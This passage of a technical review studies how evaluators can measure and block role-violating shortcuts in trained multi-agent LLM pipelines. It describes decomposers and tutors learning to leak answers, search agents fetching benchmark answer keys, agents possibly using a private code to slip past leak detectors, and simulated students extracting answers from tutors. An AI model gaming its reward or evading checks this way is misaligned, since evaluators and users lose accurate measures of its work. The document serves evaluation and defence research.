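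*Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) uses a similar separation to choose treatments as well as to measure their effects. An HIV drug affects patients through its chemistry and through how reliably they take it. The paper shows how to choose drugs that maximise the chemical effect while holding adherence at a reference level. A developer could likewise compare training methods by the score each would give if the naming habit stayed at its old level. Path-specific training objectives build this idea into the reward.

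The effect of the naming habit is a kind that researchers can still identify when a recanting witness exists. Steen and Vansteelandt give the example of a job-search workshop for unemployed people. The workshop may raise participants' confidence, which can improve their mental health directly or by helping them find work. Under independence assumptions, researchers can isolate the part of the workshop's effect on mental health that passes through employment without first passing through confidence. They cannot isolate the whole effect through employment, because confidence would then be a recanting witness.

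*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) extends this to witnesses that nobody can observe, using two measurable proxies that both carry information about the witness. For a decomposer that resolves entities internally, the proxies might be a readout of its activations and its answer to a separate question about the entity. The conditions would be hard to meet. One proxy must be unrelated to training given the hidden entity, but training can easily change how a model represents or reports the same fact. When the variables are categorical, each proxy also needs at least as many distinct values as the witness, which could be any of thousands of entities.

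### Replacing the witness with a twin

Another way around the problem is to estimate a different effect, one that ordinary data can identify. The statistician Iván Díaz proposed this in 2023, and *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the substitute works. A "recanting twin" replaces the witness in one of the witness's two uses. The twin is a random draw from the witness's values among cases with the same background. Because the draw is independent, its relationship to the original is known, and the overlap no longer matters.

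The substitute can give a noticeably different result. Suppose the evaluator of the invented pipeline treats all 100 questions as having the same background, and the twin decides only whether the decomposer has resolved the entity. With the trained wording and independently drawn names, the pipeline gets 71.6 questions right using the new decomposer's names and 48.6 using the old one's. The difference is 23, but the original effect cannot exceed 20. The twin breaks the link between wording and names even in the fully trained system, which is why the higher score is 71.6 instead of the pipeline's real score of 68. Because of such gaps, the twin method divides a total effect with two successive mediators into five parts, one for each of the four paths and a remainder.

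Twin effects are guaranteed to be zero when a path has no effect in any individual case, and to have the right sign when the path works in the same direction for everyone. Le and colleagues also show that twin effects equal the original effects when the outcome is linear and the witness and the later mediator do not interact.

Outside these conditions, Le and colleagues simulated systems for which they knew both kinds of effect. In four scenarios with a continuous mediator, the two methods ranked the paths differently in 37.5% to 59.7% of settings (the paper's abstract gives an upper limit of 56%). For the two paths through the witness, they gave the effect different signs in 8.1% to 36.7% of settings. The rankings differed more often as the correlation between the witness's treated and untreated values became more negative, and ordinary data cannot reveal that correlation. The size of the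 remainder did not predict in which settings the two methods' results would differ.

These percentages describe a grid of values that the researchers chose without a particular application in mind, so they don't estimate the chance of an error in a real study. Some disagreements about sign involved very small effects. The results are still a good reason not to rank pathways by twin effects alone when a pathway may help some cases and harm others. Planting names might do this if the decomposer sometimes resolves the wrong entity.

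Wu and colleagues require both uses of the witness in their counterfactual to refer to the same realised value for the same individual, because independent draws lose the connection between them. In a pipeline, the evaluator can preserve much of this connection by drawing the twin from reruns of the same question. A draw from a different question might put "Nepal" in a message about Texas. If random sampling is off, every rerun resolves the same entity, so the twin is identical to the witness and the two methods agree. The twin is therefore most useful for logs that nobody can replay, but its disagreement with the original effect is also hardest to check there.

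### Effects that pass through another agent

When components exchange several messages, a change in one component affects what the others do later. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) discusses an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient did badly, but would probably have recovered if the AI had recommended E. The reason may be that E is the better treatment, or that recommending E would have prompted the clinician to override the AI and choose something else.

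For a single decision, a path-specific effect can separate these explanations by letting the clinician respond to E while the AI's own recommendation remains C. Over several decisions, it can be misleading. One version also holds the AI's later recommendations and its direct influence on the patient at their actual values. If the clinician responds only to the patient's condition, this effect is always zero, even though E would have changed that condition and therefore the clinician's later choices. Restoring the AI's influence on the patient fixes this, but the effect can then be positive even when the clinician never overrides the AI.

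The agent-specific effect uses three worlds:

1. The AI recommends E, and everything unfolds naturally. The evaluator records what the clinician does.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did. The evaluator records what the AI does later.
3. The AI recommends C, the clinician repeats the actions from the first world, and the AI repeats its later actions from the second.

The effect through the clinician is the outcome in the third world minus the outcome in the second. It cannot be written as an ordinary path-specific effect, because those combine only two worlds. Here the clinician's actions come from a world in which the AI was free to respond, while the AI's actions come from the actual world.

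This effect is not identifiable in general either. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove this for outcomes more than one time step after the action, using the recanting witness criterion. They make the effect identifiable by assuming noise monotonicity. Under this assumption, each variable's possible values have a fixed order, a single random number represents chance, and a higher number never moves the variable down the order, whatever the circumstances. For example, under any given treatment, a patient with better luck recovers at least as well as one with worse luck. Any process of the kind they study can be represented by a model with this property, so the assumption restricts only the counterfactuals and the observed data cannot refute it.

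The assumption is harder to justify for messages, because sub-questions have no natural order from low to high. In a simulation where agents moved up, down or straight ahead, assuming the wrong order could produce large errors, although exactly reversing the correct order did relatively little harm. An evaluator who can replay a pipeline with its stored random numbers does not need to assume an order, but the result then depends on how the software uses those numbers.

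In a simulated sepsis ward, Triantafyllou and colleagues looked at alternative AI actions that would have raised the chance of success by more than 0.8. Even with a clinician who trusted the AI fairly often, close to 40% of these actions had an effect of more than 0.75 on success through the clinician's responses. In these cases, it would have been wrong to credit the whole improvement to the AI's choice of treatment.

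A follow-up, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides the effect of one action into a part through all later decisions and a part through the patient's condition. In one failed treatment, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. Of those 82 percentage points, about 37.4 came through later decisions by the clinician and the AI, and 44.6 through the patient's condition. The two parts do not generally add up to the total when both are measured from the same starting point, so the paper measures the second in reverse, starting from the changed system. The same dependence on order arises when an evaluator replaces a sender and a receiver.

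Agent-specific effects suit pipelines such as a tutor and a student, where an early hint can change every later turn. They could show how much of a hint's effect came through the student's own later work, but not whether the hint was legitimate.

### The precedent in fair inference

The idea of dividing causal paths into permitted and forbidden ones comes from research on discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive feature, such as gender or race, along "disallowed" causal pathways. Gender should not influence a hiring decision directly, but it may do so through qualifications that matter for the job. They connect this definition to a legal test of whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and "everything else had been the same". Which paths are fair depends on the context. For example, a fitness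 test may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants.

They also show how comparing groups can hide an effect. In an invented labour market, employers hire 5.95% of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.15% of those without one, which suggests no bias against people with convictions. But nearly all the applicants with convictions are men, whom these employers favour. If convictions were assigned at random, employers would hire 3.5% of people with one and 12.5% of people without. Comparing logged pipeline runs with and without leaks carries the same risk.

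The gains from a pipeline's sanctioned and role-violating paths may not add up to the total gain, for the same reason that the direct and indirect effects of training may not add up to the total effect. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a survey, describes a method that measures direct discrimination along one set of paths and indirect discrimination along another, and notes that the two need not have a linear relationship.

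To remove discrimination, Nabi and Shpitser limit the forbidden effect and look for the probability distribution closest to the real one that satisfies those limits. This distribution describes a hypothetical fair world, but new applicants still come from the real one, so a decision rule must account for that difference. Similarly, a pipeline score corrected for leaks describes a system without them, while the deployed decomposer still inserts names.

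Nabi and Shpitser criticise earlier work for improvising corrections when the forbidden effect was not identifiable. They argue that the problem then cannot be solved without further assumptions, and that in areas such as predicting reoffending, admitting failure is better than applying a correction that leaves discrimination in place. For a pipeline that nobody can replay, the equivalent of admitting failure is to report the range of possible shares, such as 58% to 63%, and the assumptions behind it.

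## Blocking the shortcut at test time

An evaluator who cannot give each route of a pipeline separate inputs can still block the shortcut and measure the remaining score. They can discard the runs that leaked, redact the leaking messages and rerun the receiver, or restrict what each component can read and do. Because the trained parameters stay fixed, these methods measure what the current system would lose without the shortcut, but they don't show how well it could have learned to work without it.

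### What the leaking runs would have scored

Let ℓ be the fraction of runs that leak, C the accuracy of the clean runs, and B the accuracy the leaking runs would have had without the leak. If the block leaves the clean runs alone, then

blocked score = (1 − ℓ) × C + ℓ × B

Evaluators can get ℓ and C from the logs, but not B. Those who discard the leaking runs and report C are assuming that B equals C. Others keep the leaking runs and count them as wrong, which sets B to zero. Evaluators can measure B by running the pipeline again with redaction or access restriction.

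In the invented pipeline, the decomposer planted names on 10 of the 100 questions before training and on 60 after. When the evaluator removed the names, the solver got half of those questions right.

| | Before training | After training | Gain | Share of the gain credited to leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As scored | 36% | 68% | 32 points | – |
| Leaking runs discarded | 30% | 35% | 5 points | 84% |
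| Leaking runs counted as wrong | 27% | 14% | −13 points | 141% |
| Names redacted | 32% | 44% | 12 points | 63% |

Discarding questions with leaks makes the trained pipeline look worse than it is. The decomposer can insert a name only where it has resolved the entity, and the solver does better on those questions even without the name. The decomposer fails to resolve the entity in half of the questions that remain, compared with a fifth of the full set. If leaks were concentrated in hard questions, discarding them would leave an easier test and make the pipeline look better than it is. The evaluator could compare the two versions only on questions where neither leaked, but the result would apply only to those questions.

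Counting leaks as wrong gives a lower bound on each version's blocked score, but not on the gain, because B is too low for both versions and the trained version leaks more. Here the gain computed this way is negative, even though the pipeline improved by 12 points when no names were planted.

The redacted row also differs from the 75% that came from removing names from the trained system alone, because that comparison left in place the old decomposer's leaks, which were worth 4 questions. Blocking leaks in both versions better estimates how much of the gain would disappear if neither could leak. The remaining 12 points are a controlled direct effect of training, with the planted name as the mediator, fixed at "none".

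### Search agents that find the answer key

Search agents provide real measurements of B. These agents answer questions by browsing the web, where they may find copies of the test questions and answers. Retrieving such material during the test is called search-time contamination. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) studied five agents that do well on benchmarks such as BrowseComp, whose questions take long web searches to answer. They counted a run as leaking if a pattern match found a request aimed at benchmark material and a judge model confirmed that the returned page closely matched the question. To prevent leaks, they then blocked known benchmark hosts, filtered search queries and results, and restricted file access.

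The leak rates and the scores before and after blocking come from their study. The two columns in between follow from the formula.

| Agent | Leaking runs | As scored | Leaks discarded | Leaks counted as wrong | Sites blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.7 | 70.8 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 64.2 | 63.6 | 61.5 | 64.1 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 63.4 | 59.8 | 53.1 | 58.3 |
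| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 68.6 | 66.5 | 60.3 | 65.9 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 70.2 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 69.6 |

On the questions where Agents-A1 leaked, its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 46.5% when the sites were blocked. Because it still answered almost half of them correctly, counting them all as wrong would more than double the estimated drop. For every agent, discarding the leaked questions came closer to the retest than counting them as wrong. But discarding overestimated accuracy for three agents, whose leaked questions were harder than the rest, and underestimated it for Apodex-mini and BigBang-V1, whose leaked questions were easier.

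The retest doesn't establish whether the blocks harmed the runs that didn't leak. The overall drops are close to what the leaking runs alone would produce, so either the blocks barely affected the other runs, or Pang and colleagues kept those runs' original results. Blocking GitHub could easily remove a page that an agent needs for honest research. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes more generally that looking things up is part of the ability under test on the live web, whereas a benchmark that hosts its own sites can restrict agents to approved addresses.

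A model can also answer from memory, which blocking websites does not prevent. With no web or file access, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions, compared with an average of 1.5% for a group of smaller open models. Pang and colleagues suggest that a strong model may guess a candidate answer and use search only to verify it. An agent that does this could keep its score after the block without doing the long search that the benchmark is meant to test.

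An unblocked site is also weak evidence of leakage. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats an open retrieval route as an opportunity to fetch benchmark material, which does not establish that any agent fetched any.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared flagged and unflagged medical questions, assuming they were about equally hard. Without a retest, the conclusions depend heavily on that assumption. They distinguish search results that link to benchmark material, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. Their main finding is that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%.

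That figure matches the result for Tongyi DeepResearch on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the 77 questions with no sign of contamination. But the detector found the answer in the retrieved pages for only three questions. The agent got all three right, and missing them would have lowered its overall score by 2 points. The other half of the gap comes from questions where the agent saw at most a suspicious link or the question's text, and these may have been easier. On MedQA, which consists of medical licensing questions, the same calculation gives a negative inflation because the agent scored lower overall (91.3%) than on the unflagged questions (92.8%).

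Wang and colleagues also found that Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Counting the 60 leaked questions as wrong would reduce the score to about 40%, but removing web access entirely reduced it by only 2 points. On this small sample, the leaks probably added very little, because the agent could already answer nearly all the questions without them.

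Counting leaks as wrong can also reverse a ranking. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applies this rule to base models, which have had only their initial training, where the data may have included test questions. Of four models, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average before the adjustment (85.17) and the lowest after it (68.55). On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, its score fell from 100% to 3.66%. Discarding the leaked problems instead would have left its score at 100%, since it had answered every problem correctly. The leaks covered almost the whole test, so neither figure is a useful estimate of how well the model programs. But the large adjustment shows that its lead depended on questions it may have memorised.

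### Redacting the message

Redaction keeps every question in the test, but how to remove the forbidden content is a harder decision than it looks.

Deleting the name from the sub-question "Which other county borders Pecos County?" leaves a broken message, "Which other county borders?", which nobody can answer. Replacing the name with "#1" lets the solver insert the county it found in the previous step, so this version tests roughly what the designer had asked for. In the invented pipeline, the solver got 54 of the 60 leaking questions right with the names in place and 30 after a careful redaction. If deletion left it with only 12, the measured loss would be 42 questions, more than the whole gain of 32.

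A person or model that carefully rewrites the sub-question may also make it clearer, adding help that the decomposer never gave. This would make the leak's contribution look too small. The evaluator can limit this risk by setting a rule in advance that allows changes only to the forbidden words.

As with transplants, a sham version helps detect damage from the editing itself. The evaluator edits clean messages in the same way, replacing each harmless name with a reference that the solver can resolve from an earlier answer. If accuracy on those messages falls, part of the loss on leaking messages probably comes from the unfamiliar format. The check is imperfect because a solver may handle a missing harmless name more easily than a missing answer.

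A block that replaces whole messages removes far more than the leak. Kadir tested a strict guard on 599 tutor replies. At least two of three judge models had flagged 181 of these for giving too much away. The guard replaced 581 replies with prepared text, including at least 400 that a majority had not flagged. Afterward, a majority flagged none of the replies, but the judges' helpfulness rating fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2. A student's lower score under this guard could therefore come from losing good hints as much as from losing answers.

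### What leak detectors miss

Discarding and redaction work only on detected leaks. If a detector finds 83% of leaks and the missed ones are equally helpful, redaction removes only 83% of the leaks' contribution. The missed leaks may well differ from the others, since training that penalises detected leaks favours those the detector misses.

In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write a short hint for a maths problem and another to solve the problem with it. The hint could name a useful technique or warn of a common mistake. The hint writer's reward depended on the solver's success, so it had the same incentive as a decomposer to leak the answer. The researchers checked an initial set of hints by giving the base model each hint without the problem and requiring zero correct answers in 16 samples. During training, they told the hint writer not to reveal the solution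 and used a judge model to check that the hint did not contain the answer.

A correct answer from the hint alone is strong evidence of a leak, unless the answer is easy to guess. A failure to answer is much weaker evidence that the hint is clean. The message "Imperial is in Pecos County" would pass even though the decomposer has done the solver's first step, because a reader who has not seen the question does not know to look for a neighbouring county. A hint that completes all but the last calculation can also pass if the numbers needed for that calculation appear only in the problem. A judge that looks for the final answer would miss these leaks too.

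Sixteen samples can also miss a leak by chance. If the base model recovers the answer from a hint with probability p on each attempt, the hint passes with probability

(1 − p)^16

At p = 0.1, this is about 19%. A solver trained with the hint writer may also be able to use hints that the base model cannot, including hints in a private code the two have developed.

Qu and colleagues' results allow a rough bound on the effect of leaked hints without a detector. On AIME 2025, their solver scored 33.75% without hints before training and 42.45% with hints after training. The trained solver scored 38.04% without hints, so removing them lowered the score by 4.41 points, about half of the 8.70-point gain. Even if every hint had leaked, leaks could hardly explain more than that at test time. The bound is loose because it also includes the hints' legitimate help.

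In tutoring, a detector must also determine whether the tutor or the student gave the answer. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, simulated students who tried to extract answers to maths problems. They used a digit match to flag turns that contained the final answer, then a judge model to check whether the speaker had actually disclosed it. Because the simulated students often solved the problem themselves, the researchers used separate judges for student and tutor turns. The tutor judge agreed fairly well with two human annotators (Cohen's kappa 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), though on only 30 examples. The digit match would miss an answer written in words, so the judge would never check that turn.

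The test conversation has to be long enough for leaks to appear. The most effective attacks used a made-up reason why the tutor should reveal the answer, and they succeeded in 74% of conversations on average. The successful ones took about five turns, so checking only the tutor's first reply would have missed many of them.

A learner can also collect the answer over several sessions. *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) gives the example of a problem about a bus that travels at two speeds for different lengths of time, with a fare charged per kilometre. The learner opens a new session and asks for a worked solution to a "practice" problem with different speeds, times and fares. The reply contains none of the original problem's values but shows every step needed to solve it.

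One study tested a gate that checks a tutor's replies against a ledger of what each learner has already seen. The ledger represents a solution as steps, each with an operation, such as multiplication, and the earlier steps it depends on. A step counts as derivable if the tutor has disclosed its value, or if the learner has seen its operation worked and can derive all its inputs. The gate withholds any reply that would make the final answer derivable, or that would make more than a set share, usually half, of the learner's remaining steps derivable.

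In a test with two small language models as tutors and 60 problems, renumbered practice problems leaked the solution in 58% of attempts with one model and 100% with the other. Checks on single replies or single sessions did not change these rates. The ledger cut them to 8% and 18%, and scripted honest learners still finished 98% of the problems. When the learner asked for one step per session, leak rates were 6% and 7% under both the ledger and a single-session check. The remaining leaks through practice problems occurred largely because the program that extracts the steps recognised only 82% of the renumbered problems.

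The ledger also allows a stricter test of the Pecos County message. An evaluator can ask what the message lets the solver work out that it previously had to find for itself, instead of waiting for a forbidden string to appear. But a ledger that treats every reusable method as a leak will also block legitimate teaching, so its rule for what counts as a leak has to match the role.

Some disclosures are legitimate only at certain times. A decomposer may write "Pecos County" after the solver has found it, but not before. When Kadir tested the equivalent rule for tutors, the release gate accepted all 20 authorised requests for an answer, and rejected 20 students' claims to have permission and 20 records with the wrong scope. An evaluator that saw only the message text could not distinguish these cases, and would attribute authorised help to the shortcut.

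Kadir also found that a detector's early results can be misleading. After revision, a rule-based checker identified every leak in the 200-case set used to improve it, but none in 200 new cases with different encodings. A model-based verifier found 83% of the leaks in the new cases. In a later comparison, a panel of judge models flagged only about 10% of the replies that a majority of three human raters considered leaks. The human ratings were exploratory and the raters often disagreed, but unflagged replies can clearly still contain leaks.

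### Enforcing roles with permissions

Restricting access doesn't require a leak detector, because the software blocks any forbidden action a component tries. Kim and colleagues built TeamBench around this idea. Each role runs in its own container, an isolated environment with only the files and tools it needs.

| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full requirements | Read | – | Read |
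| Short brief | Read | Read | – |
| Files being edited | – | Read and write | Read |
| Commands | – | Run | – |
| Final sign-off | – | – | Write |

All three can send messages, and the permissions do not limit what those messages contain. A planner that cannot edit a file can still send the executor finished code, so the permissions show who made the edit but not who worked out the solution. File permissions likewise would not stop Cao and colleagues' decomposer from copying a name from the passages into a message to the solver, because it needs to read the passages and write to the solver.

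TeamBench runs tasks under five conditions: a solo agent with full access, a restricted agent that has the executor's tools but not the full requirements, the full team, a team without a planner, and a team without a verifier. Kim and colleagues use the first three to calculate the Teamwork Necessity Index:

index = (team score − restricted score) ÷ max(0.05, solo score − restricted score)

If the solo agent scores 0.80, the restricted agent 0.40 and the team 0.70, the index is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, meaning the team recovers three-quarters of what a single agent loses without the requirements. The 0.05 prevents division by a number near zero, and the researchers summarise the index only over tasks with a larger gap.

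The index depends on the requirements helping a single agent, and often they did not. For six of the 13 models on the leaderboard, the restricted agent passed more tasks than the solo agent. Even a high index shows only that the team made up for the missing access. It does not distinguish a planner that explained the requirements well from one that dictated the solution.

Kim and colleagues compared prompted with enforced roles and found statistically indistinguishable pass rates of 42.7% and 40.5%. Enforcement also cut verifiers' attempts to edit the code by almost three-quarters, and the read-only files blocked the rest. The verifier's ability to edit the code therefore probably added little to the pass rate. But each group had about 150 runs, and the 95% interval for each pass rate extends roughly eight points either side, so there could still be a moderate effect.

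The comparison also changed more than the permissions, because the prompted team shared one message history while the enforced team had separate ones. A third version with enforced permissions and a shared history could have separated the two effects, but it lost 48 of its 150 planned runs, mostly to a usage quota. Its pass rate was 48.0% with the missing runs left out and 32.7% with them counted as failures. As before, the choice is between discarding runs and giving them zero credit, and it determines whether the shared-history teams look better or worse than the other enforced teams. Kim and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive.

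An apparent benefit of teamwork can also come from the grading rules. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) reanalysed TeamBench runs from six models on 28 tasks. Under the default grader, the full team passed 35.4% and a solo agent with the full requirements passed 15.9%. But solo agents often did not write the final sign-off file, which is the verifier's job in a team. Forgiving failures caused only by a missing sign-off, as TeamBench's own leaderboard does, changed the figures to 36.0% and 31.1%. This removed about three-quarters of the team's advantage, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The reanalysis is descriptive, since teams and solo agents also used different amounts of compute. It still shows why evaluators should check what caused the failures before attributing a difference to better work or to a shortcut.

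An access restriction can fail by blocking the wrong route. Heng gave teams a TeamBench task with a shared limit on commands and added a guard to enforce it. Strict pass rates over the experiment's three tasks were identical with and without the guard. The guard was counting entries in an internal ledger instead of the shell commands teams issued, which ranged from 22 to 67 against a limit of 20. It therefore stopped no overspending, and the unchanged pass rates could have been misread as evidence that overspending made no difference.

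In a second experiment, the guard counted the right commands and refused any beyond the twentieth. Ordinary teams used 57 to 72 commands across five runs. Teams that saw a live count still exceeded the limit in four of five runs. With the guard, every run stopped at exactly 20, and the average partial score was 0.874, compared with 0.860 for the ordinary teams. Five runs per group are too few to rule out a small loss in score, but these teams do not seem to have needed the extra commands.

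## Retraining with the shortcut penalised

Removing planted names cut the invented pipeline's right answers from 68 to 44. But a decomposer that had never been rewarded for planting names might have learned to write better sub-questions and scored well above 44. Testing this requires a second training run in which planting names doesn't increase the reward.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. A mouse on an icy floor chooses to go left or right, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Suppose someone lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. A mouse that keeps choosing right now gets the cheese with probability 0.30. A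 mouse that can learn from repeated trials switches to the left and gets it with probability 0.70 again.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) calls a change post-policy if it comes after the agents have settled on their policies (their rules for choosing actions), and pre-policy if the agents can still adapt to it. Redaction is post-policy because the trained parameters are frozen. Retraining is pre-policy, and pre-policy questions can have more than one answer. In one of the paper's examples, a worker decides whether to go to university and a hiring system responds. Several pairs of policies are stable, meaning that neither side would gain by changing only its own, and the worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5 depending on the pair. Two training runs under the same penalty can also produce different policies, so one run is a weak basis for estimating the shortcut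 share.

In principle, a retrained pipeline should score at least as well as a redacted one, because the decomposer could learn to write the same messages that redaction produces, with "#1" in place of "Nepal", and get the redacted score without leaking. If retraining gives a lower score than redaction, either the training failed to find those messages or the penalty discouraged something besides leaks.

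### How Role Anchor works

Cao and colleagues' penalty, Role Anchor, contains no leak detector. It relies on the effect that a component's instructions have on its next word. At each position in the text, the model computes its predictions twice, once under the full role prompt and once under a neutral prompt that leaves the restrictions out. For the text so far, h, and a possible next token, v, Cao and colleagues define the role utility as

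u(h, v) = log p(v | h, role prompt) − log p(v | h, neutral prompt)

A positive value means that the role prompt makes the token more likely. The next step is mean-centring, which subtracts the average over a set of candidate tokens:

ū(h, v) = u(h, v) − average of u(h, v′) over the candidates v′

The candidates are the five tokens that the current model considers most likely. A frozen copy of the component, saved before reinforcement learning, supplies reference values for the same tokens, and the loss measures how far the current values have moved from them:

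role loss = average over positions and candidates of (ū of current model − ū of frozen copy)²

Training then maximises the expected reward minus λ times the role loss, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The extra predictions lengthened a decomposer run from about 4 hours to 4.7. The method requires access to a model's probabilities and parameters, so developers cannot apply it to a model they can reach only through a company's interface.

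In the following invented case, "#1" and "Nepal" are the only possible tokens at one position:

| | Chance of "#1", neutral prompt | Chance of "#1", role prompt | Centred utility of "#1" | Role loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 90% | 1.10 | 0 |
| Fewer leaks under both prompts | 75% | 96% | 1.10 | 0 |
| Role prompt has no effect | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.21 |
| More leaks under both prompts | 10% | 50% | 1.10 | 0 |

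The second row shows why centring matters. The model has improved, and the role prompt still multiplies the odds of "#1" by nine, as it did before training. But the uncentred utilities of both tokens have fallen by 0.34. This uniform shift doesn't affect what the model writes, because probabilities must sum to one. Without centring, the loss would be 0.34², or about 0.11, and training would penalise a legitimate improvement.

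The last row shows a gap in the method. The decomposer now leaks half the time instead of a tenth, yet the loss is zero because the role prompt still multiplies the odds by nine. Role Anchor preserves the effect of the instructions, which is only a proxy for the instructed behaviour. The gap seems to have done little harm in the experiments, since the anchored decomposer's insertion rate stayed near its starting value of 0.14. Establishing this required the role-fidelity probe, because a low role loss would not have been enough.

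The method can only preserve an effect that exists at the start, so Cao and colleagues ran a calibration check before training. The role prompt lowered the decomposer's insertion rate from 0.21 to 0.13. It raised the reader's score on swapped evidence from 0.580 to 0.659 and lowered its score on unrelated passages from 0.272 to 0.205. These effects are all in the right direction but modest. The decomposer's neutral prompt also asks for chained sub-questions with "#" references, so the log-ratio mainly captures the ban on writing answers and does little to preserve the rest of the role. For the reader, the check used the original model, but the frozen copy had already been trained for three epochs on example answers.

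### The 86% figure

The anchor cut the decomposer pipeline's gain from 0.310 to 0.057, for a final accuracy of 0.297. On these averages, the share of the gain that vanished is

1 − 0.057 ÷ 0.310 = 82%

Cao and colleagues report 86%, plus or minus 19, as the average over their three seeds. Averaging the shares weights each seed equally, while the ratio of the average gains gives more weight to seeds with large gains. Suppose the seeds gained 0.41, 0.31 and 0.21 without the anchor, and 0.17, 0 and 0 with it. The ratio of the averages would again be 82%, while the average of the three shares would be 86%.

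The gap between 82% and 86% is small compared with the other uncertainties. If the 19 is a standard deviation, a 95% interval for the average runs from roughly 39% to 133%, because three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. The test set also has only 200 questions, so a score near 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.03, and the whole anchored gain amounts to about 11 questions. Another 13 right answers would have lowered the share to about 61%.

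A sweep over penalty strengths shows this variation directly. At a strength of 1.00, the same as in the main comparison, accuracy in the sweep was 0.35, a gain of 0.11 over the starting point. Dividing that gain by the main run's unpenalised gain gives a share of 65%. Accuracy was lower still at strengths between 0.10 and 0.50, even though those settings let more leaks through. Cao and colleagues suggest that a strong anchor forces the decomposer to find a legitimate strategy that it does not fully adopt under a moderate anchor. If so, a share computed at a moderate strength partly measures how badly the training went. Noise is an equally plausible explanation for differences of this size.

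The anchored decomposer still leaks names into its questions. Its insertion rate of 0.143 is about what it was before training, so the comparison covers only the leaks that training added. Leaks of the original kind contribute to both the starting score of 0.240 and the anchored score of 0.297, and training may have moved them to questions where they help more.

Most of the gain probably depended on something that the anchor prevents. The anchored and unanchored pipelines differ by about 51 questions out of 200, too many to attribute to the choice of test questions, and their insertion rates differ by a factor of four. Three seeds are too few to determine whether the share of the gain that depended on it is 65% or 95%.

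### A negative share

In the main comparison for the retrieval pipeline, the anchor lowered accuracy by 0.067, from 0.447 to 0.380. Cao and colleagues attribute the small drop to the reader having a legitimate way to improve, which the decomposer, with its weak solver, mostly lacked.

The sweep gives a different picture. Its unpenalised run reached only 0.34, and a mild penalty of 0.02 raised accuracy to 0.41, the highest value in the sweep. The shortcut share from retraining is

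(unpenalised score − penalised score) ÷ (unpenalised score − starting score)

With 0.34 and 0.41, the numerator is −0.07, so the share is negative for any starting score below 0.34. Using the main comparison's 0.447 instead of 0.34 makes the numerator +0.037. The sign depends on which of the two unpenalised training runs the evaluator uses, and those runs differ from each other by more than the anchor's estimated effect on the score.

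A negative share makes sense as a comparison of two ways to train, though not as a fraction of a gain. Cao and colleagues suggest that memory may be a noisier source than the passages, in which case a reader that learns to rely on memory misses a better method. A shortcut can help at every step of training and still leave the system worse off than if it had never been available. Blocking the reader's memory at test time could not reveal this, because the reader would not have learned the better method.

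### One tutor, several penalties

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their tutor under a whole range of penalties. For each conversation,

reward = student's solve rate − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

The solve rate runs from 0 to 1. If giving away the solution would raise it from 0.5 to 0.9, a leak that the judges catch increases the tutor's reward at λ = 0.25 but reduces it at λ = 0.5. Above λ = 1, any leak that the judges are sure to catch reduces the reward. Higher penalties still change the tutor's incentives, because judges make mistakes. A useful hint with a 10% chance of rejection carries an average penalty of 0.05 at λ = 0.5 and 0.15 at λ = 1.5, so a strong penalty also discourages help that comes close to giving away the solution.

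The baseline is the untrained tutor, which had an improvement of 11.3 points and a leak rate of 29.3%. Compared with this baseline, training without a penalty added 24.9 points. The last two columns below are derived from the study's results. In the "hard" version, a rejected conversation earns −1 no matter how well the student does.

| Penalty | Student's improvement (points) | Conversations with a leak | Added gain that survives | Shortcut share |
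|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 89.5% | 100% | – |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 79% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 56% | 44% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 54% | 46% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 71% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 40% | 60% |
| Hard, 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 5% | 95% |
| Hard, 1.0, with private planning | 20.5 | 6.9% | 37% | 63% |

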